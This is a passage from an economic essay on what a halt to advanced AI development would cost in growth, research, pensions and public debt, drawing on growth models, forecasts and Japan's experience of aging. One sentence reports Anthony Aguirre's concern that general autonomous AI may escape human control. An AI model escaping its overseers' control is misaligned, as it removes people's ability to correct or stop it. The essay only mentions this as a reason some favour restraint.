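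A few economists have built models in which growth continues despite a falling population. In one, by Sasaki and Hoshida, machines and buildings remain as the population shrinks, so each remaining person has more to work with. Jones objects that the model assumes machines never wear out. In reality, capital loses roughly 3 to 5% of its value each year, while populations shrink by perhaps 1% at most, so the existing capital per person doesn't grow. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) also allows for a case in which technical progress compensates for a declining population, but in the range of values its model treats as conventional, faster population growth still means faster productivity growth.

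### AI as extra researchers

S in the growth equation can include AI systems as well as people. If an AI system can do everything that a human researcher does, each running copy adds one to S, or more if it works faster. Human researchers take 25 years to grow up and finish their education, but developers can add copies as soon as they have the chips and electricity to run them. They can increase their supply of both much faster than the 4% a year that steady growth requires.

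Research can also increase the number of researchers. Better technology makes the economy richer, and a richer economy can buy more chips to run more AI researchers. With human researchers this loop is weak, because a richer country does not have more children. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) gives the condition for the loop to keep growth accelerating. If a 1% increase in every input that money can buy more of raises output by d%, then d must exceed about 0.68 when β is 3.1. Today d is probably near a third, because money buys machines but not additional people. It would be close to 1 if AI could do most human work. So the estimate of 3.1 for β, which makes growth with human researchers look fragile, is compatible with very fast growth once machines can replace them.

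The equation probably overstates what AI researchers would contribute, for two reasons. Many copies of one system may pursue the same ideas. Jones allows for duplication even among human researchers, and in his preferred version, doubling their number raises the flow of ideas by only about 68%. Some economists also argue that researchers and their equipment depend on each other. If so, a million AI scientists sharing the existing laboratories would soon have to wait to use them.

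A halt would keep advanced AI out of the research workforce for as long as it lasted, leaving human researchers with whatever help narrow AI and existing models could give them. If the halt ended, however, most of the lost technological progress could be made up. In the model, technology depends on the total research done by people and machines, regardless of when they did it. If the number of researchers stayed constant for 50 years instead of growing steadily, the missing research would equal about 110 years of work by the original workforce. An AI workforce ten times that size could do this research in roughly a decade, if each AI researcher were as useful as a person.

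## How much growth a halt would forgo, and how much narrow AI and existing models could supply

A shortage of researchers would slow growth without AI, but the cost of a halt also depends on how much AI would have added. Forecasts of that are very far apart. A briefing from Princeton (2026) gives both ends of the range: Dario Amodei of Anthropic projects growth of 10 to 20% a year, while the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.5% in total over a decade. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks the outcome will probably fall somewhere in between. (This is the Charles Jones of the Empty Planet. He finished the paper before going on leave from Stanford in June 2026 to work for Anthropic.)

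### Acemoglu's estimate

To get his figure, Acemoglu started with studies suggesting that AI could do or help with about 20% of the work in the American economy. He estimated that within ten years firms would find AI worth paying for in just under a quarter of those cases, or 4.6% of all work. Where firms used AI, their costs would fall by a little over 14%. Multiplying that saving by the 4.6% share gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.7% over the decade. He then lowered it to about 0.5%, because later uses of AI would involve harder tasks.

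Acemoglu's (2024) estimate is very sensitive to its inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and got 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his figure. Acemoglu also limited his claim to the next decade, because he saw no reliable way to forecast AI's effects two or three decades ahead, so his estimate doesn't measure how much growth a decades-long halt would forgo.

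The 20% figure in this calculation is now badly out of date because the studies behind it assessed 2023 models. The research group METR found that in mid-2024 the best models could complete software tasks that take a person about 11 minutes, with a 50% success rate. Jones reports that by mid-2026 they could complete 12-hour tasks at the same success rate.

His caution about adoption has held up better. Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors questioned 6,000 executives through central bank surveys. About 70% of firms were using AI, but the executives reported little effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. They did expect AI to double productivity growth over the next three.

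National statistics don't yet show whether AI has sped up productivity growth. Fortune (2026) reported that Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford estimated American productivity growth at 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade, and sees the start of a "harvest phase". In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, Frey (2026) prefers a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of running people and machines harder. That measure rose by only 0.2%. Neither figure isolates AI's contribution, and Brynjolfsson wants to see several more periods of strong growth before he calls it a trend.

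### Why the remaining human work matters so much

The main economic argument for expecting modest growth is about bottlenecks, which Jones calls "weak links." He points out that a desktop computer is now nearly 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the 1970s, but economists like him are not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate and which hypothesis to test.

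Suppose, for example, that a laboratory needs three years to design a drug and six years to test it. If AI designs drugs instantly, each one takes six years instead of nine, so the laboratory finishes 50% more drugs a year. After that, further improvements in AI design won't increase the laboratory's output unless testing also gets faster.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same reasoning to a whole economy. If AI performs tasks that make up a share s of the economy, with unlimited productivity, then

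new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. A σ of 0.5 and an s of one third give the 50% gain in the drug example.

| Share of the economy that AI does perfectly | Output multiplies by (σ = 0.3) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% (cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
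| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3, so perfect AI for all cognitive work raises output by less than a fifth. But other economists' estimates of σ range from below 1 to above 1, and at 1 or more there are no bottlenecks. The formula also leaves out what displaced workers do next. If former office workers moved into the jobs that still needed people, output would rise further.

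The two economists then assume that machines take over more tasks each year. If machines keep improving relative to workers at the pace they have in American business since 1950, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. If every kind of machine improves as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and incomes explode before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

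The 13% loss after more than 30 years may understate what a halt would forgo, because it is measured against steady growth in a model where the workforce expands by 1% a year. In the richest countries the workforce is about to shrink, and growth would probably slow without AI. Jones notes that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and that neither electricity nor computers permanently raised that rate. Without them, though, growth might have slowed as older technologies ran out of room to improve. AI may likewise only keep growth at 2%, but a halt would still forgo a lot if growth without AI would have dropped to 1%.

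### Growth of 4% a year, 15% or more

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI's abilities are growing explosively but doubt that the economy will keep pace. They consider growth of 4 to 5% a year a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, though they stress that this is not a forecast. Even that would be very high for a rich country. An economy growing 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years, while one growing 16.6% a year expands tenfold in 15 years and a hundredfold in 30.

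They argue that double-digit growth needs five things to happen together:

- Firms automate work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, rather than on things that need human workers or scarce materials.
- Customers can afford the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research and makes technology itself advance explosively.

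The condition about spending restates the bottleneck argument. When machines make something very cheap, people tend to spend a smaller share of their income on it, so further improvements matter less to the economy as a whole. On the need for customers, *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026) adds that heavy automation would raise the share of output going to investment, which could leave the consumer market too small to make further AI innovation profitable.

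In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), Korinek, Jones and colleagues calculated how much different rates of AI progress would raise American output by 2030, without estimating how likely each rate is. Output is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than it would be without AI, depending on the scenario. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and the economy grows by 15% a year. By comparison, the economist Diane Coyle writes in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) that the spread of broadband added about one percentage point to American growth in the late 1990s.

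Most of the gain in these scenarios comes from AI doing existing work. Faster research adds well under 1% to output per worker by 2030, even in the extreme case, because laboratories still need people for physical tasks and new ideas take time to accumulate. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics and some of the ways research and automation speed each other up, so the effect could be larger. But over a few years, the lost research that worried the critics in the previous section accounts for a small part of the growth a halt would forgo.

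Economists as a group expect less growth than Moll and Imas do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 69 economists gave a median forecast of 2.5% growth a year. They gave a 14% chance to a scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperforms every human at many tasks and robots can do nearly all industrial work. In that scenario they expected 3.5% growth a year, which would make the American economy 25% larger in 2050 than in their main forecast.

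At the other extreme, Bayesian Investor (2026) expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly on the view that automation will come sooner than Jones allows for. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet that American output per person would grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. They staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and a partner (Marginal Revolution, *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026). At those odds, the bet is attractive to MacAskill's side if they think the chance of such growth is above 20%, and to Moll's side if they think it is lower.

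### Slow adoption postpones the cost

New technologies usually take decades to spread. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of power in the American economy until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*. Factory owners had to rearrange their buildings and production lines before they gained much from small electric motors. If AI spreads in the same way, a short halt would forgo little growth while it lasts, but a long one would include the years when the gains would have been largest.

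Suppose advanced AI would eventually add 2.5 percentage points to annual growth, roughly the gap between Moll and Imas's baseline and the ordinary 2%. It could add the full amount at once, or its contribution could rise evenly from zero over 30 years and then stay there.

| Length of halt | Lost output at the end, if AI's full effect is immediate | Lost output at the end, if the effect builds over 30 years |
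|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 12% | 1% |
| 20 years | 39% | 15% |
| 50 years | 71% | 58% |

The 1% figure for a five-year halt is a little misleading, though. A build-up that starts five years late also finishes five years late, and by then the economy is 12% smaller than it would have been without the halt. Slow adoption only postpones that loss. The loss would be smaller if firms spent the halt learning to use the models they already had, because they would then adopt better ones faster afterwards.

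### Would stopping AI mean stopping technology?

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, thinks the objection gets stronger every year. He expects AI that can replace human labour to speed up growth by a factor of ten or more, and then to drive nearly all innovation and improvement in living standards. Stopping it would therefore amount to stopping technology in general, he argues, although people who want to do so often say they favour technology and growth and are making a single exception. He compares a pause now to pausing electricity in 1880, since most later technologies came to depend on that one.

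The share of growth that a halt would forgo depends on which of the forecasts above is right. If the economy would grow by 2% a year without advanced AI, then AI accounts for just over half of growth at 4.5% a year and nearly nine-tenths at 15%. In Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario, it accounts for less than a fifth. In each case a halt would take away only AI's share. Engineers would go on improving batteries, vaccines and machine tools about as fast as they would have in a world without advanced AI.

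Jones and Tonetti's historical work supports Barnett better than his own growth forecast does. They estimate that if American firms had automated no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving the machines they already used, productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87% lower. The figure is rough, partly because they asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when. A halt would still allow new automation, but not the kind that can be applied to almost any task. Ordinary machines and software might fill much of the gap over 20 years, but it is harder to be confident that they would over 50.

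One critic replied to Barnett that even if AI's basic intelligence stayed at its 2027 level, growth would still rise above 5% a year, because companies would keep adapting the models to robots and other uses. Barnett was very sceptical. He said most plans for a pause would restrict computing power, which robot developers need a lot of for training in simulation. He granted that a halt would slow robotics less than chatbots, since robotics is limited mainly by a lack of data.

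### What existing models could still add

Acemoglu's method is better suited to estimating growth during a halt than to the question he asked. He took AI's capabilities as more or less fixed and calculated the gain as firms adopted it, which is roughly what would happen during a halt. Models frozen in 2027 would be far more capable than the ones he had in mind. If they could eventually cut costs by 30% on 20% of all work, productivity would rise by 6%, or about 0.3 percentage points a year over 20 years of adoption.

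A one-off gain of 6% would nearly make up the shortfall from the first two decades of a halt, if the aim is only to preserve ordinary growth. In the previous section's example, with a constant number of researchers, technology was 7% below the level steady growth would have reached after 20 years, and 25% below it after 50. The same gain would leave most of the 50-year gap open.

Existing models can also help with research. If they made every researcher twice as productive, technology in the same example would stay ahead of the steady-growth path for about 30 years before falling behind. Doubling is an optimistic assumption, because existing models can't run most laboratory experiments. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) describes scenarios by Imas and co-authors in which AI takes on the non-physical part of research. In these scenarios, output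 only doubles in some fields but rises fifteenfold in computer science and statistics.

Supporters of a halt have two reasons not to rely too heavily on old models. A model trained in 2026 would have no information about the science of 2045 except what users supplied. Governments would also be most inclined to restrict the models most useful for research. Scher and colleagues themselves want controls on the use of any model that could substantially automate AI development.

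### What narrow AI could supply

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, made the fullest case for doing without advanced AI in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He thinks the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system, which can then replace people and may escape their control. Systems that lack at least one of these properties can remain tools. AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein structures extremely well but does nothing else, and a self-driving car acts on its own but only drives. Aguirre hopes that such "tool AI" could provide much of what people want from advanced AI, including scientific and medical progress.

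Aguirre's proposal leaves more room for AI than the draft treaty does. He would allow new general assistants that act only under close human direction, whereas the treaty would cap the training of all new general models and make exceptions mainly for specialised ones. Ralston, who recommends specialised models and wider use of today's general ones, is closer to the treaty. The evidence for Aguirre's and Ralston's optimism comes mostly from a few successful narrow systems.

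The best example of useful narrow AI is AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind used to predict the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Two of its researchers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. DeepMind's weather model GraphCast (2023) produced ten-day global forecasts in under a minute and beat the leading European physics-based model on about 90% of the measures its developers tested. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that its driverless taxis had about 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same 57 million miles.

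Technology would still advance under a halt that kept such systems. But all three had advantages that many problems lack. AlphaFold trained on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over five decades, and GraphCast on about 40 years of weather records. In both cases, predictions were easy to check. Waymo had no such archive to start from, and it took more than a decade to offer driverless rides in a handful of cities. Narrow AI can also speed up one step of a process while the next stays slow. Knowing a protein's structure helps chemists design a drug, but the drug still has to go through years of trials.

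General models can attempt whatever problem a researcher brings to them. Moll and Imas cite OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about the equations that describe how fluids flow, as evidence that an explosion in capabilities has already begun. Jones notes that general models can also summarise a literature, write code, prove theorems and suggest experiments. They are therefore useful at many of the steps between one narrow system and the next. But they face the fewest physical bottlenecks in mathematics, so success there is weak evidence about how fast they could speed up medicine. If a halt began in 2027, people could keep using models that had already achieved such results, unless governments restricted them.

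Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks there may be many ways to build less dangerous AI with many of the same benefits. But he guesses that the trade-off "will bite harder" than Aguirre hopes, and he warns supporters of restraint against playing it down. He doesn't estimate the size of the loss, but he still favours restraint, probably for at least a few years.

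*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, simulates the American economy from 2025 to 2045 under two scenarios, one in which AI only helps people do their work and one in which autonomous agents can replace both workers and researchers. In the first scenario, AI added about 0.2 percentage points a year to ordinary growth. In the second, growth was on average 3.8 points a year higher than in the first.

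A few runs with explosive growth pull that average up. The median difference was 2.6 percentage points, which after 20 years would leave an economy limited to tools about 40% smaller than one with agents. Part of this gap comes from Sytsma's assumption that growth with tools depends on the growth of the human population. The tools he models are also weaker than those a halt starting in 2027 would leave in use, since existing models can already work on their own for hours. He also assumes that the agents are safe, so the 40% is the loss from giving up safe advanced AI, which supporters of a halt say no one can build yet.

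## Pensions, health care and public debt in aging countries without an AI boom

Governments in aging countries have promised pensions and medical care to people who will retire during a halt. Critics of a halt say a slow-growing economy could not afford to keep those promises. Growth helps less than one might expect, because much of the promised spending rises as a country gets richer.

### What growth does for pensions

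Most public pensions are pay-as-you-go, which means that this year's workers pay for this year's pensioners. If contributions exactly cover the cost, then

contribution rate = (average pension ÷ average wage) × (pensioners ÷ workers)

Suppose the average pension is half the average wage. Workers then have to pay 15% of their wages for pensions when there are 30 pensioners per 100 workers, and 27.5% when there are 55.

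The growth rate does not appear in this equation. If wages double and pensions double with them, workers still pay 27.5%. Growth lowers the rate workers pay only where pensions rise more slowly than wages. US Social Security works partly in this way, as *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) explains. A new retiree's pension reflects wage growth up to retirement, but afterwards it rises only with prices. Faster growth therefore saves the system money because older retirees' pensions fall further behind wages.

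Real wage growth moderately reduces the share of wages needed to fund pensions that rise only with prices. Suppose people retire on half the average wage, their pensions then rise only with prices, and retirement lasts 20 years. With 55 pensioners per 100 workers, the contribution rate is 27.5% if real wages are flat and 22.7% if they grow by 2% a year, so losing all that growth costs workers about 5% of their wages. Going from 30 to 55 pensioners per 100 workers costs them more than 10% of their wages at either growth rate.

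Growth matters more for whether workers can bear the higher rate. Suppose the number of pensioners rises from 30 to 55 per 100 workers over 30 years, and pensions keep pace with wages. Take-home pay then falls by 15% if wages don't grow, stays level if they grow by about 0.5% a year, and rises by a third if they grow by 1.5% a year. In the earlier example with a constant number of researchers, technology grows faster than 0.5% a year for about 40 years. On those numbers, aging would absorb much of the growth in pay during a long halt, but workers would not get poorer until late in it, if at all.

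### When public debt stays steady

Governments can also borrow to cover the cost. Economists usually measure public debt against GDP, the yearly output of the economy, and they separate interest from the rest of the budget. The primary balance is revenue minus all spending except interest. To keep debt at a steady share of GDP, a government needs

primary balance = debt × (interest rate − growth rate) ÷ (1 + growth rate)

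with growth in nominal terms, so that it includes inflation. Interest makes the debt bigger, while growth makes the economy bigger relative to the debt.

A country with debt of 120% of GDP that pays 3% interest can run a primary deficit of about 1.2% of GDP forever without its debt ratio rising, if its economy grows by 4% a year. If growth drops to 2%, it needs a primary surplus of about 1.2% to keep the ratio stable. The government has to make up the difference, 2.3% of GDP every year, with higher taxes or lower spending.

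But this example holds the interest rate at 3%, and slower growth tends to bring lower interest rates, partly because firms have fewer profitable investments to borrow for. If interest fell to 1% along with growth, the country could return to a deficit of 1.2%. According to Dynan and her co-authors, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes the official American projections, expects interest rates to change by about as much as productivity growth does. Even then, a slowdown would hurt for some years, because a government keeps paying the old rate on bonds it has already sold.

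### The American projections

CBO (2026) projects that federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 120% in 2036 under current law. American Action Forum's *CBO Projects Troubling Long-Term Budget Outlook* summarises CBO's longer projections, which run to 2056.

| Share of US GDP | 2026 | 2056 |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security and federal health programmes | 11.2% | 14.1% |
| Interest | 3.3% | 6.9% |
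| All other federal spending | 8.8% | 6.9% |
| Revenue | 17.5% | 18.8% |
| Deficit | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| Debt | 101% | 175% |

Spending on pensions and health care grows by 2.9% of GDP, but CBO expects a fall in other spending and a rise in revenue to slightly more than offset this, so the primary deficit shrinks from 2.5% to 2.2% of GDP. Debt climbs mainly because the government never closes this deficit and interest accumulates. Congress may not let other spending shrink, however. Auerbach and Gale (2026), in *An Update on the Federal Budget Outlook*, calculate that debt would reach 211% of GDP if Congress extended temporary tax cuts and maintained government services.

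These projections include very little AI. CBO assumes AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the coming decade, making output 1% larger in 2036, as Fortune (2026) reported. CBO has published no figure for later years. The 175% projection is therefore already close to a forecast for a country without an AI boom, and a halt would remove little of the growth CBO has counted on. But Ma (2026) reported in *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone* that CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, expects AI to raise the growth forecasts due in early 2027.

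Interest rates are a more immediate worry. CBO assumed the government would pay an average of 4.1% on ten-year bonds in 2026, but by late September the rate was 5.2%. If rates settled one point above the baseline, debt would reach 222% of GDP in 2056, according to a CBO letter quoted in *CBO Issues Scary As Hell New Debt Projections That Will Profoundly Impact* (2026), a press release from the Senate Budget Committee's Democrats.

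The baseline also assumes that total factor productivity in most of the private sector will grow by an average of 1.1% a year for 30 years. Someone who expects a shortage of researchers will find that too optimistic. In 2024 CBO calculated that if productivity growth were half a percentage point lower, debt would reach 211% of GDP in 2054 instead of 166%, as the American Action Forum reported. Output would be about 14% lower and interest rates half a percentage point lower.

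That scenario is a reasonable stand-in for a long halt. In the worked example with a constant number of researchers, technology grows by an average of about 0.85% a year over the first 30 years instead of 1.3%, a shortfall nearly as large as the one in CBO's scenario. Less debt would build up in the example, though, because growth fades gradually rather than being lower from the start. A 20-year halt would add well under half as much debt as a 30-year one, because the annual budget shortfall widens as the economy falls further behind.

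### Europe and other rich countries

Europe spends more now, but its projected increase is smaller. Public pensions cost EU countries 11.4% of GDP on average, according to the Finnish Centre for Pensions' *EU's pension expenditure projection up to 2070*. In its 2024 Ageing Report, the European Commission projected that combined spending on pensions, health care, long-term care and education would rise by only about 1.2 percentage points of GDP between 2022 and 2070. The projected change varies widely by country, from an increase of more than 10 points in Luxembourg to a decrease of over two in Greece.

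European governments have kept the projected increase small partly by passing reforms under which pensions will fall relative to wages. Future pensioners will bear much of the cost of aging unless politicians reverse the reforms. The European Commission assumes that productivity will follow past trends, with no AI boom, so Europe's official plans don't depend on one.

In 2021 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated that keeping public services and benefits at their existing standard without letting debt rise would cost its median member nearly 8% of GDP more by 2060. This is much higher than the Commission's figure, largely because the OECD assumes that governments maintain standards, while the Commission assumes that they carry out cuts they have already legislated. The International Monetary Fund, which looks only a few years ahead, expected in October 2025 that public debt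 worldwide would pass 100% of GDP by 2029.

### How far AI would improve public finances

Dynan and her co-authors estimate that if AI added half a percentage point to annual US productivity growth for 30 years, output would end up 16% higher than in the Congressional Budget Office's baseline, and federal debt would be 39 percentage points lower, at about 136% of GDP. That would offset roughly half of the projected rise in debt.

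Of those 39 points, 30 come from spending that grows more slowly than the economy. Retirees' pensions fall behind wages, fewer people are poor enough to qualify for help, and programmes such as defence, transport and research shrink relative to GDP. Only 2 points come from higher revenue relative to GDP, and 7 from the effect of growth and interest rates on existing debt. Dynan and her co-authors suspect that much of the improvement would not happen, because Congress has for decades kept revenue and most spending outside the biggest benefit programmes roughly stable relative to GDP. If it did so again, Americans would have better public services and higher pensions, but nearly as much debt.

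This weakens the claim that a halt would ruin public finances, since it suggests that governments would spend much of what an AI boom brought in. But the same reasoning also raises a problem for supporters of a halt, because a government that expands its services in good times has to restrain them in bad ones, and voters may resist such restraint more than they would resist going without an expansion.

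Health care is the clearest case of a cost that rises with income. Over the long run, CBO assumes that federal health spending per patient grows at the same rate as GDP per person, plus an additional amount. Economic growth therefore doesn't reduce the burden of health care on the budget. Slower growth would slow the rise in costs, partly by holding down the pay of doctors and nurses.

AI might cut health costs directly. Administration takes up about a quarter of American health spending, and optimists hope that AI will eliminate much of it, according to Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine. Existing models could do a lot of that paperwork during a halt. The magazine also notes that medical advances would help older people live longer, which would raise spending on pensions and on Medicare, the federal health programme for older people. This extra spending would offset part of AI's benefit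 to the budget, but it is a poor reason to want a halt, since longer lives are among the main benefits of AI.

The United States taxes wages more heavily than income from capital, so the government collects less if AI shifts income from workers to the owners of machines and software. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) compares a top rate of 37% on wages with 21% on corporate profits and 23.8% on long-term capital gains.

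In the most disruptive scenario modeled by Dynan and her co-authors, AI adds one percentage point to productivity growth, but many workers permanently lose their jobs and all the new income goes to wealthy owners of capital. Debt then falls by 49 points relative to the baseline. If wealthy workers and owners shared the gains, it would fall by 94 points, to below today's level. Congress could collect some of the difference by taxing capital more, although investors might then invest less or move money abroad.

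Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) find larger and faster gains in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* They estimate that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut annual deficits from about 6% of GDP to 2% within ten years. But longer lives, lost jobs, lightly taxed capital income, higher interest rates and an AI arms race could together offset more than half of that improvement.

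The Budget Lab at Yale also found that future debt depends on whether workers keep their jobs. With rapid growth and full employment, debt in 2035 would be about 100% of GDP, roughly where it is now. If AI put people out of work and the government paid them modest benefits, debt would be around 108% of GDP, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). At the low end of estimates, the think tank Third Way puts AI's effect on the 2035 deficit at only 0.3% of GDP.

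Swagel roughly estimated that the economy would have to grow 5 to 6% a year after inflation to hold debt steady with no change in taxes or spending rules, assuming interest rates of 4 to 5%. The economist Wolfers (2026) also gives a figure of about 6% in *Could the AI Boom Solve America's Debt Problem?* Researchers at the Penn Wharton Budget Model estimate 3.5 to 4%, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks 3% would be enough.

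Bessent's figure is hard to reconcile with the debt formula. With debt at 100% of GDP, a primary deficit of 2.6% and interest at 4.5%, nominal growth has to be a little over 7% to keep that ratio from rising, or about 5% after 2% inflation. Moll and Imas's baseline of 4 to 5% would come close, but the 2.5% that economists typically forecast would fall well short. An AI boom would therefore rescue American public finances without political sacrifice only if the more optimistic growth forecasts were right. In that case, a halt would cost far more in lost income than in lost tax revenue.

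### Higher taxes, lower benefits or a debt crisis

Warnings that pension systems will "go bankrupt" confuse running out of reserves with being unable to pay any benefits. Social Security's retirement fund, for example, is due to use up its reserves in 2032, as AEI, a conservative think tank, notes. Workers' contributions would still cover roughly three-quarters of the promised pensions, and Congress would have to cut benefits, raise taxes or borrow. It will face that choice with or without a halt, because 2032 is too soon for AI to have added much to payrolls.

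The later costs are large but within the range that governments have managed before. AEI reports that spending on Social Security and Medicare will exceed the programmes' own taxes and premiums by an average of 5.2% of GDP between 2047 and 2056, up from 2.7% in 2026. American governments could raise an additional 2.5% of GDP and still tax less than most of Western Europe does. Slow growth would add 45 points of debt in CBO's scenario, which is 1.5% of GDP a year when spread over 30 years, and less if Congress acted early enough to save on interest. France and Italy have less room to raise taxes because theirs are already high.

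Higher taxes would leave workers with less, and lower benefits would fall hardest on old people with no savings, but the government would still function. A solvency crisis is more dangerous. It begins when lenders doubt that a government will repay them and demand higher interest, which widens the deficit and gives them more reason to doubt. At debt of 175% of GDP, each extra percentage point of interest eventually costs 1.75% of GDP a year, compared with about 1% at today's debt level.

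So far, lenders have reacted mildly. Swagel estimates that each percentage point added to the debt ratio raises long-term interest rates by only 0.015 points. At that rate, an increase in the ratio from 101% to 175% over three decades would raise interest rates by about 1.1 points. But his estimate describes ordinary conditions, not a crisis, and nobody knows how much debt would set one off. Greece lost lenders' confidence in 2010 with less debt than Japan had at the time, and Japan has since avoided default while owing more than twice its annual output.

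Greece could not create the euros it owed, but countries that borrow in their own currency, such as Japan and the United States, can have their central banks buy their bonds. They are therefore more likely to have high inflation than to default, and inflation would also cut the real value of any pension that didn't rise with prices.

Slow growth makes a crisis more likely by adding to debt, but governments can prevent it by raising taxes or cutting spending in time. These measures appear to do little economic harm. According to CBO's letter, stabilising the debt ratio would leave the American economy 1.4% larger after 30 years than under current law. A halt would mainly make the measures harder to pass, because legislators would have to divide losses among voters whose incomes were barely rising.

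If a halt had a believable end date, governments would have some reason to borrow more while it lasted, because people living after it, with advanced AI, would probably be much richer and could repay the debt more easily. Dynan and her co-authors mention a similar argument for letting people today share in expected gains from AI, although they think it unclear whether this justifies larger deficits. Lenders would also need to believe the end date. A government that borrowed in expectation of an AI boom in the 2040s would struggle to repay if the other members of the coalition then voted to continue the halt.

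## Japan since 1990 as a test of aging without collapse

Japan has already been through much of what critics of a halt predict for other rich countries. It has the oldest population of any large country, its workforce began to shrink three decades ago, and its government owes about twice what the economy produces in a year.

Japan's economic trouble began with a financial crash rather than with aging. In the late 1980s investors bid up Japanese shares and land to very high prices. The Nikkei share index peaked at the end of 1989, fell more than 60% by the summer of 1992, and did not pass that peak until February 2024. Banks had lent heavily against land, so when land prices fell, many borrowers could not repay. The banks put off admitting their losses for years, and in November 1997 a large bank and one of the four biggest stockbrokers collapsed.

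Consumer prices then began to fall and, with short breaks, kept falling slowly until about 2013. Falling prices make debts harder to repay, because wages and sales shrink while the debt stays the same. The Bank of Japan could do little to encourage spending, since it had already cut its interest rate to about zero in 1999.

Japan's population aged 15 to 64 peaked at about 87 million in 1995 and fell to about 74 million by 2024. The government borrowed to support the economy and to pay for more pensions and medical care, while its tax revenue stayed below its 1990 level until 2018. Public debt passed 200% of GDP in the years after the 2008 financial crisis, and the IMF (2026) puts it at 228% for 2022.

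### Growth per person and growth per working-age adult

Japan's total output grew by 0.83% a year between 1991 and 2019, less than a third of the American rate. *The Wealth of Working Nations* (Fernández-Villaverde, Ventura and Yao, 2023) argues that this slow growth mostly reflects how few people there were to do the work, though many economists have blamed policy. The paper compares Spain and the G7 countries (the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Canada) by dividing each country's output by the number of people aged 15 to 64 instead of by the whole population.

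| Average yearly growth, 1991–2019 | Japan | United States | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0.83% | 2.58% | 0.70% |
| GDP per person | 0.76% | 1.63% | 0.52% |
| GDP per working-age adult | 1.39% | 1.65% | 0.79% |
| GDP per hour worked | 1.26% | 1.53% | 0.71% |
| GDP per worker | 0.65% | 1.49% | 0.45% |

GDP per person allows for America's faster population growth, but it still counts a pensioner the same as a worker. For small changes,

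growth in GDP per person ≈ growth in GDP per working-age adult + growth in the working-age share of the population

In Japan the working-age share of the population fell by 0.62% a year, or about a sixth over the 28 years. Output per working-age adult rose by 47%, but because of this decline, output per person rose by only 24%. In the United States the working-age share hardly changed, and output per person rose by 57%.

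Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues also found that Japan slightly outgrew the United States on their measure from 1998 to 2019, by 31.9% to 29.5%. Starting in 1998 favors Japan, which was in recession that year while America was booming. Their measure also includes the output of people over 64 but excludes those people from the headcount, and about a quarter of older Japanese work. When they raised the cut-off to 69, Japan's growth dropped to 1.21% a year and America's to 1.58%.

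Japan looks much worse on output per worker, mainly because the average worker's hours had fallen by about 16% by 2019, as full-time jobs became less gruelling and more people worked part-time. Output per hour is therefore a better measure of productivity growth, and it grew only about a quarter of a percentage point a year more slowly in Japan than in the United States. That comparison ends in 2019, however, and Japan has since slipped in the OECD's productivity rankings, from 21st in 2018 to 28th, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Labor Productivity Falls to 28th among OECD Countries*.

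Output per person is still a good measure of living standards, as Fernández-Villaverde and his co-authors accept. But even by that measure, Japan grew by about three-quarters of a per cent a year, which is slow growth rather than stagnation.

### What held up and what did not

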